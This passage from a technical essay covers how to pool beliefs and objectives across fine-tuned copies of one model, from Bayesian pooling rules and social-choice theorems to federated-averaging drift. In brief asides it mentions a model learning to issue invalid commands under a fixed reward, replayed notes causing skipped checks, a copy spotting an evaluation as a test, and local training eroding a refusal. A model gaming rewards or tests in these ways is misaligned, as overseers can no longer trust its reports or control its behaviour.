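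The converse can be proved in *n* steps, one for each copy. Suppose every copy starts with the uniform distribution U, and the pool's output is P₀. Copy 1 could have reached any belief P₁ from U by learning evidence whose likelihood in each state is P₁(s). By the axiom, the pool's output must change by the same factor, so F(P₁, U, …, U) is proportional to P₀ · P₁. Changing copy 2's belief from U to P₂ then multiplies the output by P₂, up to normalization, and the same step is repeated until every copy has its actual belief.

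The proof does not determine P₀. If no copy has learned anything, each copy's belief is still p, and the pooled belief should be p too. P₀ · pⁿ must then be proportional to p, so P₀ is proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹, which gives the formula derived above. Dietrich and List also discuss a rival condition, under which uniform beliefs must always pool to a uniform belief. This condition yields the plain product. They find it plausible only for people with no shared background information, and copies of one base model share a great deal. The library case violates the condition, since both copies have uniform beliefs and the right answer is 0.8.

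### Rules for public and private evidence

Real copies will receive both kinds of evidence, so a single rule for both would be convenient. Dietrich (2019), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, classifies information by who learns it (everyone, one member or some members) and by whether it is an event in the group's list of states. Events are easier to handle because any geometric formula that gives every member a positive weight can incorporate them, whoever learns them.

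Evidence that only shifts the odds is harder to handle. Under mild conditions, the members' weights must sum to one if the evidence is public, but each weight must be one if it is private. No group of two or more can meet both requirements, so no rule that uses only the members' current beliefs works for both kinds of evidence.

This result does not apply to the formula from *Bayesian Group Belief*, because that formula also takes priors as input. When all members learn the same thing, the shared prior changes along with their beliefs, so the formula counts the news only once. A developer that sends a security bulletin to all twenty copies should therefore give it to the base model too, and use the base model's updated probability as p.

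### Separate data can still give dependent evidence

The independence assumption is easy to violate. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes a simple example, though for another purpose, in which a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different flip land heads, and each gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Given both flips, the correct probability is 3/4, but multiplying the experts' odds for the next flip gives 4/5. The pooled answer is wrong because both observed flips depend on the coin's bias, so they remain related even given the result of the next flip. Pooling the experts' beliefs about the bias first, and then predicting the flip, gives exactly 3/4. Similarly, copies that watch different customers should pool their beliefs about the underlying fraud rate before predicting whether the next payment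 is fraudulent.

Copies may also misread separate evidence in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are correlated, and more strongly when the models share a developer or base architecture. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. In that study, pairs from the same model family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs, so mixing families may not help much.

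*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula by Clemen and Winkler for how informative correlated sources are. If *k* sources have normally distributed errors with equal variance and correlation ρ, they are as informative as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten copies are as informative as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more copies never raises that figure above two.

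### Double counting

*Double counting* means treating one piece of evidence as several. If ten copies read the same bulletin, which multiplies the odds of a fault by four, each might move from prior odds of ¼ to a probability of 0.5. The multiplicative pool then puts the odds at ¼ × 4¹⁰, or 262,144 to 1, when they should be even. Averaging ten independent findings would be an equally large mistake in the other direction, but less dangerous because it leaves the model open to correction, whereas a model at 262,144 to 1 would need nine equally strong findings against the fault to return to even odds.

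Bara measured the effect in more than 20,000 calls to a language model that read synthetic documents. As the number of reports on a single document rose from 1 to 32, pooling them as if they were independent gave far too much confidence, and the share of stated ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. Adding separate documents while keeping the number of reports fixed removed the problem. Repeated readings of one document added some information, because a second reading can correct an error in the first, but the gain was small because the errors had a correlation of about 0.72.

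A common remedy for double counting is to instruct a model to count each source once, but this is right only when a source's reports are exact copies. Shao and colleagues built 2,976 puzzles in which two sources each issue three reports on a yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one if the reports are copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles with unrelated errors, which moved their answers further from the correct probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5 also became less accurate on those puzzles, but it became more accurate on those where the reports were copies.

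### Dividing out shared evidence

If the developer knows what the copies share, it can correct for it. Suppose the bank's and retailer's copies both read a bulletin that doubles the odds of a fault, and each also has a private finding that doubles them again. Each still goes from 0.2 to 0.5. The bulletin alone would have taken them to odds of 1 to 2, and this shared belief now does the job of the prior:

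P(s) ∝ P₁(s) · P₂(s)/P₁₂(s)

P₁₂ is the belief supported by the evidence that copies 1 and 2 share. The pooled odds are 1 × 1/(1/2) = 2, or a probability of 0.667. This is between the answer for identical evidence and the answer for independent evidence.

With three copies, two may share evidence that the third lacks. Dietrich works through a jury in which juror 3 heard two witnesses, juror 1 heard only the first and juror 2 only the second. His method merges two beliefs at a time and divides each product by the belief that their common evidence supports. For this jury, the result is P₁P₂P₃/(P₁₃P₂₃), where P₁₃ and P₂₃ are the beliefs supported by the evidence juror 3 shares with jurors 1 and 2 respectively. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 4, each witness doubles them, and jurors 1 and 2 each have a private observation that doubles them again. All three jurors then report a probability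 of 0.5. The correct pooled odds are 4 to 1, but ignoring the overlap would give 16 to 1.

The method becomes impractical if every possible group of copies has information that only its members share, since twenty copies form more than a million groups. Dietrich points out that members can avoid the method by telling everyone what they share before they pool their beliefs. If the shared items are public documents, a developer can instead show each one to the base model and measure its effect directly.

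All of this depends on records of where reports come from. Bara distinguishes a record of each report's original sources, a record of which reports derive from which, and a model of how strongly reports with a common source depend on each other. The two records do not determine the model. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) suggests also recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. In its experiments with a shared feed, groups accepted rumours more than half the time, even when a judge could consult the original material.

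The log should come from the system that delivers the documents, not from the copies' own text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claim about a source changes how much weight a model gives the evidence, even when nothing authenticates the claim. The developer also cannot safely infer overlap from similar wording. When Bara changed how reports presented their content, a deduplication program's estimate of the number of distinct groups changed by 1.4. A fourfold change in the true number of sources changed the estimate by only 0.04.

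### When the overlap is unknown

Engineers who combine sensor readings have a cautious rule for this case, *covariance intersection*. For two estimates of one quantity with variances V₁ and V₂, it sets the combined variance V by

1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

with w between zero and one. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that both have a variance of 1. Independent errors would justify a combined variance of 0.5, but identical errors would justify no improvement at all. Covariance intersection gives 1 whatever the value of w. For normally distributed beliefs the rule is a geometric pool, as Wu and colleagues note, so the geometric pool is also a reasonable default when nobody knows who saw what. It does waste independent evidence, and *State Estimation* (2026) calls its results pessimistic for that reason. Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual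 Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, describe methods for wholly unknown correlation as mature and methods for partial knowledge as an active research area.

Forecasters often take a middle course called *extremising*, which pushes an average further from the prior. One version takes the factor by which each copy changed the prior odds, raises the geometric mean of these factors to a power d, and multiplies the prior odds by the result. For the library, d = 1 gives a probability of 0.5, d = 1.5 gives 0.667 and d = 2 gives 0.8. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), forecasts need more extremising when the information behind them overlaps less. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), forecasts from close collaborators need little. The developer can choose the d that would have given the lowest loss on questions whose answers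 it knows. That d will be too high if the copies later start reading the same sources.

### Treating the reports as data

*Supra-Bayesian pooling* takes the idea of learning from past reports further. An outside observer treats the reports themselves as evidence and asks how probable that set of reports would be in each state:

P(s | reports) ∝ p(s) · Pr(P₁, …, Pₙ | s)

Suppose the two copies are sixteen times as likely to both report 0.5 when a claim of this kind is true as when it is false. The observer's probability then rises from 0.2 to 0.8. If they are only four times as likely to do so, it rises to 0.5. The observer doesn't have to identify overlap, shared errors or overconfidence, because the calculation already allows for them.

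Dietrich objects that it is unclear where these likelihoods would come from, and that a group might find it harder to agree on them than on the original question. In *A theory of Bayesian groups* he adds that the result is the observer's belief, not the group's. These objections are not decisive here, because the developer is an outside observer and can collect past answers. But the likelihoods would be hard to estimate from those answers, because twenty copies can produce far more combinations of reports than any record will contain, and the copies keep changing. The developer would have to assume a simple form for the dependence between reports, such as normal errors with known correlations, which *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) describes as a tractable case.

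The geometric pool gives exactly the supra-Bayesian answer in a special case from Baccelli and Stewart's *Support for Geometric Pooling* (2020), where members share a prior, learn only true events, know what the others might have learned, and reveal their full probabilities. Suppose four causes are equally likely at first, one copy rules out the fourth, and another rules out the second and third. The geometric pool gives the first cause a probability of 1, whatever positive weights the copies have. A linear pool with equal weights gives that cause 0.417 and spreads the rest over causes that one of the copies has ruled out.

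The library findings only shifted the odds, so the theorem doesn't apply to a pool over "fault" and "no fault". It would apply if the states also specified whether each finding had occurred, and the geometric pool over those eight states does give a fault a probability of 0.8. But copies that reported such detailed beliefs would reveal their evidence, so the developer could apply Bayes's rule directly. The theorem is a good argument against linear pools, but it gives little support to geometric averages of probabilities for yes-or-no questions.

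For two copies that have each moved from 0.2 to 0.5, the options are as follows.

| What the copies saw | Pooling rule | What the developer needs | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same data | Linear or geometric pool | The reports | 0.5 |
| Disjoint data, independent given the answer | Multiplicative pool | The reports and the base model's probability | 0.8 |
| Overlapping data | Multiplicative pool, with the shared evidence divided out | A log of sources and the belief that the shared evidence alone supports | 0.667 in the bulletin example |
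| Data with unknown overlap | Geometric pool, extremised only as far as past results justify | The reports, plus the base model's probability and settled questions for extremising | 0.5, or more if past results support it |

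## Keeping objectives separate from beliefs

Copies that agree about the facts can still have different objectives, so a developer who pools them may have to combine their objectives as well as their beliefs. Economists have proved that a group can rarely combine both without overruling choices that all its members favour. This conflict disappears if the copies share one objective. That is a good reason to fix the objective and pool only the beliefs, although this is hard to do in a neural network.

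The proofs represent an objective by a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome. An option's *expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes, and an agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change its preferences. A trained network may not behave as if it had a utility function, so the theorems are a standard for judging it, as Bayes's rule is for judging its beliefs.

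### Pooling values when beliefs agree

The basic result comes from the economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It assumes that every member of a group maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The last condition is called *Pareto indifference*. In the form that Mongin (1994) gives the theorem, the group's utility function must then be

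u = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where uᵢ is member *i*'s utility function and the other letters are constants. Pareto indifference makes the group's expected utility depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two options, each member values the toss halfway between them, and so does the group. The same is true of a coin with any bias, and a function that preserves all such mixtures has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

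The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Pareto indifference even allows them to be negative. A stronger condition rules out negative weights by requiring that the group never reverse a preference all its members share. Because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary, a copy whose scores run from 0 to 100 will outweigh one whose scores run from 0 to 1 unless the developer decides how the two scales compare.

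### Why a group can't pool both

In Harsanyi's setting, the members of a group all face the same lotteries, so they agree on every probability. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, call this rather restrictive, because people who all want peace and prosperity have very different views on how to get them.

Without that agreement, the theorem no longer holds. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) assumes that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. It also assumes that the group keeps any beliefs all members share and never chooses an option when every member prefers another. The group can meet all these conditions only by always adopting the same member's beliefs.

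Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993) reached a similar conclusion for a single fixed set of members, without assuming a general procedure. The result requires that the members' probabilities be finely divisible and that no member's probabilities or utilities be a weighted combination of the others'. If the group must be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are (Pareto indifference), it then adopts one member's beliefs or values. If it must also share any preference that some members hold and none opposes, no solution exists unless the members have identical beliefs or identical values. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that such a compromise exists between two expected-utility maximisers only under very restrictive conditions. Their proof assumed that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. *Shared Preferences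 and State-Dependent Utilities* extends the result to utilities that do, as when an hour without payments costs a shop more during a sale.

A little algebra shows where the conflict arises. By Mongin's results, the group's probabilities and utilities must both be weighted sums of the members'. Take two members, and give member 1 a weight of λ for beliefs and α for values. Let PᵢUⱼ be an option's expected utility under member *i*'s beliefs and member *j*'s utilities. The group's expected utility is then

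λα·P₁U₁ + (1 − λ)(1 − α)·P₂U₂ + λ(1 − α)·P₁U₂ + (1 − λ)α·P₂U₁

The members' own preferences depend only on P₁U₁ and P₂U₂. Two options can match on both and still differ in the last two terms, which combine one member's beliefs with the other's values. Unless one member's utilities are a rescaling of the other's, Pareto indifference therefore requires λ(1 − α) and (1 − λ)α to be zero. That happens only if λ and α are both one or both zero, so one member determines both the group's beliefs and its values.

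The mixed terms cause no trouble when the copies all share the same beliefs or the same values, because the terms then reduce to the copies' own expected utilities. They are also harmless in some larger groups. If four copies hold every combination of two sets of beliefs and two sets of values, each mixed term is one copy's actual expected utility, and equal weights respect every unanimous preference. A developer can't count on twenty copies fitting this pattern.

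### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The usual solution is to weaken the Pareto condition. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hope that an influx of goods and people will end the old way of life. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. This is *spurious unanimity*, in which people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. Mongin argues that it gives an outside body no reason either to fund the bridge or to refuse.

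Such cases are not rare. If two members have different, finely divisible probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite ways, infinitely many choices will produce spurious unanimity. The impossibility proof also depends on spurious unanimity, because it applies the Pareto condition to at least one genuine agreement and one spurious one.

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each gives winning a utility of 1, dying −5 and not fighting 0, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Each therefore expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel. But their average utility is −2 whoever wins, so a group that weighs their utilities equally would refuse the duel whatever it believed about who would win.

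They solve this by applying Pareto indifference only to options whose outcomes depend on events to which every member gives the same probability. A group that maximises expected utility meets this *restricted Pareto condition* if and only if its utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. The proof of the linear pool uses a simple bet. If everyone gives an event a probability of ½, everyone is indifferent between winning a prize when it happens and winning the same prize when it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of ½. The proof extends this to other probabilities.

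This condition still accepts some agreements that it should reject. Mongin imagines an urn with few white balls, from which two people each draw a ball in private and then replace it. Suppose that 10% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one. Each gives a probability of 0.1 that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person would also have to have drawn a white ball. An observer who hears both reports can work out that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even. The findings about the payments library had the same structure.

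Dietrich adds that a shared belief can rest on contradictory beliefs. Some Britons might expect Brexit to harm the economy because they believe that government advisers predicted harm and are reliable. Others might expect harm because they believe that the advisers denied it and are usually wrong. Dietrich therefore applies Pareto indifference only when the members agree on the probability of every event.

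### Linear values and geometric beliefs

Because this Pareto condition is minimal, Dietrich can require more of the group's rationality. The group must also maximise expected utility, respond continuously to its members' preferences and update by Bayes's rule when everyone learns that an event is true. With three or more states and fixed member utilities, a group meets all these conditions if and only if it pools utilities linearly and probabilities geometrically.

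The argument for geometric beliefs is the one about ratios described earlier. The argument for values first shows that the group's utilities can't depend on its members' beliefs. Learning that an event happened changes a member's probabilities but not its utilities, and the group must react in the same way. A chain of such updates connects any two sets of beliefs. Suppose the members start with the first set and all learn that state *s* is true. They would have reached the same certainty if they had started with their belief split evenly between *s* and *t*. From that even split they could instead have learned *t*, which would have left them with the same beliefs as learning *t* from the second set. The group's utilities don't change at any step, so they are the same for both sets. When all members share the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem shows that the group's utilities are a weighted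 sum of the members' utilities, so this also holds when their beliefs differ. Hylland and Zeckhauser had to assume that a group's values are independent of its members' beliefs, but here it follows from Bayesian updating.

Dietrich works through a version of the duel with three states. Gentleman 1 is stronger in the first, gentleman 2 is stronger in the second, and gentleman 2 has a better weapon in the third, so gentleman 1 wins only in the first. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. The news is that gentleman 2 does not have a better weapon. Both group rules give the gentlemen equal weight.

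| | Utility if 1 wins, if 2 wins | Probabilities before the news | Value of a duel before | Probabilities after the news | Value of a duel after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 1, −5 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.94, 0.06, 0 | 0.67 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0, 1 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| Linear values, linear beliefs | 0.5, −2 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28, 0 | −0.19 |
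| Linear values, geometric beliefs | 0.5, −2 | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | 0.01 |

Both pooling rules at first reject a duel that both gentlemen want. After the news, applying Bayes's rule to the linear pool should change its probabilities from 0.50 and 0.10 to 0.83 and 0.17, which would make a duel worth 0.08. But averaging the gentlemen's updated beliefs gives 0.72 and 0.28, which violates Bayes's rule and leads the group to refuse again. The geometric pool gives 0.80 and 0.20 whether updating comes before or after pooling, and it now narrowly accepts the duel.

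That acceptance depends heavily on the value weights. If gentleman 1's utilities had a weight of 0.54 instead of 0.5, the duel's expected utility for the group would be slightly negative. The theorem also doesn't show that geometric pooling is the right way to combine private evidence. Its more useful lesson for a developer is that new evidence should change the group's beliefs but not its values.

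### Letting priority follow the better predictor

If a group insists on the full Pareto condition, its values will change in response to evidence. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who jointly build a machine to act for them. Each has its own utilities and beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. They want a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, when each party judges by its own beliefs.

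Because the machine can choose between policies at random, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some starting weights, where Eᵢ is an expectation under party *i*'s beliefs. Each expectation is a sum over everything the machine might observe. Once it has observed *o*, it should therefore choose the action that maximises

w₁·P₁(o)·E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂·P₂(o)·E₂[U₂ | o]

where Pᵢ(o) is the probability that party *i* gave to those observations, given the machine's earlier actions. A party that predicted them better gains weight, and the machine gives its utilities priority.

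In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split. If the robot starts with equal weights on their utilities, seeing a red cake shifts the weights to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that no fixed weights can match this policy. A weight on Alice's utility below 1/3 gives Bob the cake whatever its colour, a weight between 1/3 and 2/3 splits it, and a higher one gives it to Alice. If the parties share their beliefs, the probability factors cancel and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

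The impossibility results do not apply to the machine because it has no single set of beliefs. It evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, so the mixed terms never arise. If the parties were copies with different objectives, nothing the bank's copy had learned would help serve the hospital copy's objective, which would defeat the purpose of pooling.

Priority could also shift very fast. Suppose the retailer's copy assigns each new observation a probability of 0.6 and the hospital's copy assigns it 0.5. After ten observations, the retailer's objective has about six times its original relative weight, and after fifty, about 9,100 times. This could happen just because most of the pooled model's work came from shops. Predicting shoppers well is not evidence that closing a sale matters more than a patient's safety, and Critch acknowledges that many people regard mixing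 "is" and "ought" in this way as an error.

The result assumes that the parties still disagree when they know each other's beliefs. Critch calls this unrealistic when one party knows that the other has seen things it hasn't, and suggests that a party might trade some weight for the information. Copies of one model trained on different data are in that position. Aumann's theorem, which Mongin cites, shows that agents who start from the same prior must hold the same probabilities if their updated probabilities are common knowledge. Ideal Bayesian copies would therefore have no disagreements left to bet on once they had fully compared beliefs. Real copies may still disagree, because gradient training doesn't follow Bayes's rule.

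*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* also questions the criterion itself, arguing that an improvement everyone expects is less compelling when their beliefs differ. Alice and Bob expect a combined 54 from their bet, but it always yields a total of 30, less than the 40 they would get from an even split. Two companies that jointly own a machine might still want such a deal, but a developer has no obligation to honour bets between copies that it trained.

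### Holding the objective fixed

If all the copies are supposed to share one objective, the developer can leave that objective out when combining what they have learned. Suppose the base model treats letting a fraudulent payment through as ten times as bad as stopping an honest one. If p is the probability of fraud, the model should stop a payment when 10p > 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/11, or about 0.09. The retailer's copy has drifted until it treats the first mistake as only twice as bad, which raises its threshold to 1/3. The bank's copy still uses the original ratio of 10. Averaging the two ratios gives 6 and a threshold of 1/7, or about 0.14.

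Suppose both copies give a payment a 0.12 probability of fraud. The base model would have stopped it, but a model with averaged values lets it through, even though neither copy has learned anything about fraud that justifies the change. If the developer pools only the probabilities and applies the original ratio of ten, the model stops the payment. The developer can also choose whichever method of pooling beliefs suits the evidence, because there is no longer a disagreement about values that could conflict with that choice.

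This risks discarding something useful. The hospital's copy may have learned that patients want plainer letters, and the bank may have good reasons to be stricter than a shop. Much of this can count as belief if the objective is general enough. For example, the objective "write letters that patients understand" can stay fixed while the model learns which letters patients understand. The developer can put real differences between clients into each client's instructions, so that a shop's preference for speed isn't applied to the bank. But fixing the objective also preserves any mistakes the developer made when choosing it.

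A harder problem is telling whether a copy's objectives or its beliefs have changed. Dietrich notes that an agent's beliefs can no longer be uniquely inferred from its observed choices once its utilities may depend on the state of the world. In the payments case, a copy that halves the cost it assigns to missed fraud stops a payment only when the odds of fraud exceed 1 to 5. A copy that keeps the original costs but halves its estimate of the odds behaves the same way. The developer would want to discard the first change but might want to keep the second if evidence supports it.

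Asking a copy for its probabilities helps if those numbers guide its actions. The developer can also state the facts in the question, for example that a payment has a 0.12 probability of fraud, and ask each copy what to do. If a copy accepts the given probability but answers differently from the base model, this suggests that its objective has changed. This method works less well when the copy treats the given probability as one more piece of evidence or recognises the question as a test.

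### Reward models, written rules and frozen weights

A developer can hold an objective constant by using the same *reward model*, a separate network that scores a model's answers, for every copy and for the pooled model. Averaging the copies can't change the reward model, but the pooled model is affected by it only if the developer trains against it again or uses it to choose between answers. The reward model also contains beliefs. To score "let the payment through", it has to estimate whether the payment is fraudulent, and if it predates a new kind of fraud, it will reward the wrong answer. Scoring outcomes instead of actions avoids much of this problem, because the pooled model can then estimate how likely each outcome is.

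Keeping a reward fixed also doesn't guarantee that it is the right target or that training makes the model pursue it. For example, Cursor's Composer learned to issue invalid commands while its reward calculation stayed the same.

Written rules are easier to inspect, since people can compare versions line by line, and every copy can receive the same document. But a model still has to interpret the rules. To follow a rule against disclosing confidential information, for example, it must judge what counts as confidential, and local training changes the weights it uses to make that judgement. The bank's copy and the retailer's copy could therefore interpret the same rule differently, and averaging their weights would produce an interpretation that nobody specified.

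Freezing some of the network's weights does not fix its behaviour, because behaviour also depends on the weights that are still trained. Suppose a model refuses a request *x* when v·h(x) > 1, where h(x) is a list of features that earlier layers compute and v is a list of frozen weights. Before local training, a harmful request gives v·h(x) = 2 and the model refuses. If training changes the earlier layers so that the same request gives 0.8, the model complies, although v and the threshold have not changed. Freezing the earlier layers instead keeps the features the same, but training the later layers changes their effect. Small trainable additions to a frozen network can change its behaviour for the same reason.

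Freezing all the weights and storing what the copies learn as notes removes this problem, but text can also change what a model does. Replayed text alone caused the skipped checks that Mirtaheri and colleagues observed. Even a true note, such as one saying that a client dislikes delays, may make a model more likely to approve payments.

The separation is most secure when the frozen part is outside the network that learns and its inputs have a known meaning. For payments, the pooled model can estimate the probability of fraud, and a short program with a fixed threshold can make the decision. Local training can make the estimate wrong but can't change the threshold. Training that rewards approved payments could still teach the model to give lower estimates, so the developer should score them against confirmed cases of fraud. A discharge letter can't be divided this way, because every sentence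 involves a choice about what to tell the patient. For work like that, the objective remains partly in the weights, and any method that pools those weights can change it.

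## Pooling updates during training

Federated learning repeatedly averages the copies' weights during training, so any effect on the objective can build up from round to round. Its standard method often converges to weights that minimise a different loss from the one the developer specified, even if every participant is honest. Researchers have identified the causes and devised several corrections, but have tested most only on small models.

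### A round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced *federated averaging*, or FedAvg, to train models on phones without uploading their owners' messages and photos. The developer first specifies a weighted loss:

F(θ) = p₁F₁(θ) + … + pₙFₙ(θ)

Here Fᵢ is the average loss on copy *i*'s data, and pᵢ is usually copy *i*'s share of all the training examples. Each round then has four steps:

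1. The server chooses some or all of the copies and sends them the shared weights θ.
2. Each chosen copy trains on its own data. If it has nᵢ examples, goes through them E times and uses B examples per gradient step, it takes E·nᵢ/B steps.
3. Each copy sends its new weights back to the server.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to copies with more examples, and the result becomes the shared weights for the next round.

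Starting every copy from the same weights is essential. McMahan and colleagues trained two models to recognise digits, each on a separate sample of 600 images, and averaged their weights. The averaged model was much worse than either original when the two had started from different random weights, but better than both when they had started from the same ones. FedAvg gives the copies the same starting weights every round, whereas one-off merging relies on the copies having shared starting weights once, before they were trained separately.

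The local steps reduce communication because each copy sends its weights once per round instead of after every step. Longer local training may also reveal less about the data. McMahan and colleagues note that one gradient from a simple word-counting model shows exactly which words a user typed, while the sum of many gradients from a larger network is harder to decode.

### Why many local steps change the target

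If each copy takes one plain gradient step with learning rate η, the average is

p₁(θ − η∇F₁(θ)) + … + pₙ(θ − η∇Fₙ(θ)) = θ − η∇F(θ)

This is exactly one step on the stated loss, because the shares sum to one and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

The second step breaks the equality, because each copy now computes its gradient at its own weights. Let Hᵢ be the curvature of copy *i*'s loss, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the weights move. After two steps the average is approximately

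θ − 2η∇F(θ) + η²·[p₁H₁∇F₁(θ) + … + pₙHₙ∇Fₙ(θ)]

At the optimum of F, the middle term is zero. The last term is also zero if all the copies have the same curvature. If their curvatures differ, it usually pushes the shared weights away from the optimum.

Two examples show how large the error can be. Suppose a model has a single weight *x* that controls how readily it stops a payment. Copy 1's loss is ½x², which is lowest at *x* = 0, and copy 2's is ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at *x* = 1. The developer weights the two losses equally, so the joint optimum is *x* = 0.5. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves a copy 10% of the remaining distance to its own optimum.

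Now let copy 1 take one step per round and copy 2 take ten. Copy 1 covers 10% of the distance to its optimum, and copy 2 covers 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. A run that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.638 in the first round and continues until the two movements cancel:

0.1·(0 − x) + 0.651·(1 − x) = 0

The solution is *x* = 0.867, which would be the right answer if copy 2's loss counted 6.5 times as much as copy 1's. Copy 1's loss there is 0.376, three times its value at the joint optimum.

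Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) call this *objective inconsistency* in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*. They prove that, for losses like these and a small learning rate, FedAvg converges to the average of the copies' optima, weighted by how many steps each copy takes. In the example, that average is 10/11, or about 0.909, so lowering the learning rate makes the error worse.

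Ordinary training settings can produce unequal step counts. If every copy goes through its data the same number of times, the copy at a bank with ten times as many examples as a hospital takes ten times as many steps as the hospital's copy. The stated loss already gives the bank ten times the hospital's weight, so by Wang and colleagues' formula the bank's effective weight is a hundred times the hospital's.

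Taking equal numbers of steps doesn't always bring training to the joint optimum. In the second example both copies take ten steps, but copy 2's loss is 2(x − 1)², four times as curved as copy 1's, so the same error adds four times as much loss. The joint optimum is now 0.8. Each round moves copy 1 by 65.1% of the distance to its optimum and copy 2 by 99.4%, and training settles at 0.994/(0.651 + 0.994) = 0.604. Copy 2 has almost reached its optimum by the end of each round, so the greater curvature of its loss hardly affects the result. With one step each, training settles at 0.8. With two it settles at 0.77, with five at 0.69, and with unlimited local training at 0.5, the plain average of the two optima.

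This is client drift, and a lower learning rate reduces it. At a rate of 0.01, the second example settles at 0.778, but each round closes only 22% of the remaining gap instead of 82%. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) proves that drift can slow FedAvg down even when every copy takes part in every round and uses all its data at every step.

Although the copies followed their instructions exactly in both examples, the first pooled model stops payments too readily and the second does not stop them readily enough.

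### Four corrections

*FedProx* limits how far each copy can move. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, add a penalty to the local loss, so that copy *i* minimises

Fᵢ(θ) + (μ/2)·‖θ − θₜ‖²

where θₜ is the shared model at the start of the round and μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the second example, μ = 1 moves the result from 0.604 to 0.642. Raising μ to 10 moves it to 0.759, but each round then closes only 19% of the gap. Wang and colleagues prove the same trade-off more generally: a stronger penalty reduces the inconsistency without removing it, and slows training.

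*FedNova*, which Wang and colleagues propose, corrects for unequal numbers of steps. The server divides each copy's update Δᵢ by its number of steps Kᵢ before averaging, then multiplies the result by a typical number of steps τ:

θ ← θ + τ·(p₁Δ₁/K₁ + … + pₙΔₙ/Kₙ)

FedNova restores the stated loss when the learning rate is small. In the first example, where the optimum is 0.5, a rate of 0.1 makes it overcorrect from 0.867 to 0.394, because copy 2's later steps are shorter than its first and dividing its update by ten treats them all as equal. At a rate of 0.01, the result is 0.489, close to the optimum. In the second example, FedNova changes nothing because both copies take ten steps.

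*SCAFFOLD* corrects the direction of every local step. Copy *i* stores an estimate cᵢ of its own gradient, called a *control variate*, and the server stores the average c of these estimates. The local step becomes

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η·(∇Fᵢ(θᵢ) − cᵢ + c)

At the end of the round, the copy updates cᵢ, either to its gradient at the shared weights or to the average of its gradients during the round. In the second example, the copies' gradients at 0.8 are 0.8 and −0.8, which move the copies apart under FedAvg. With correct control variates, each copy subtracts its own gradient and adds the average, which is zero, so neither moves. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise describes the ideal control variate as the one that cancels a copy's gradient at the joint optimum, which gives all the copies the same optimum.

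*FedDyn* changes the local loss instead of the local steps. Acar, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning Based on Dynamic Regularization*, have each copy minimise

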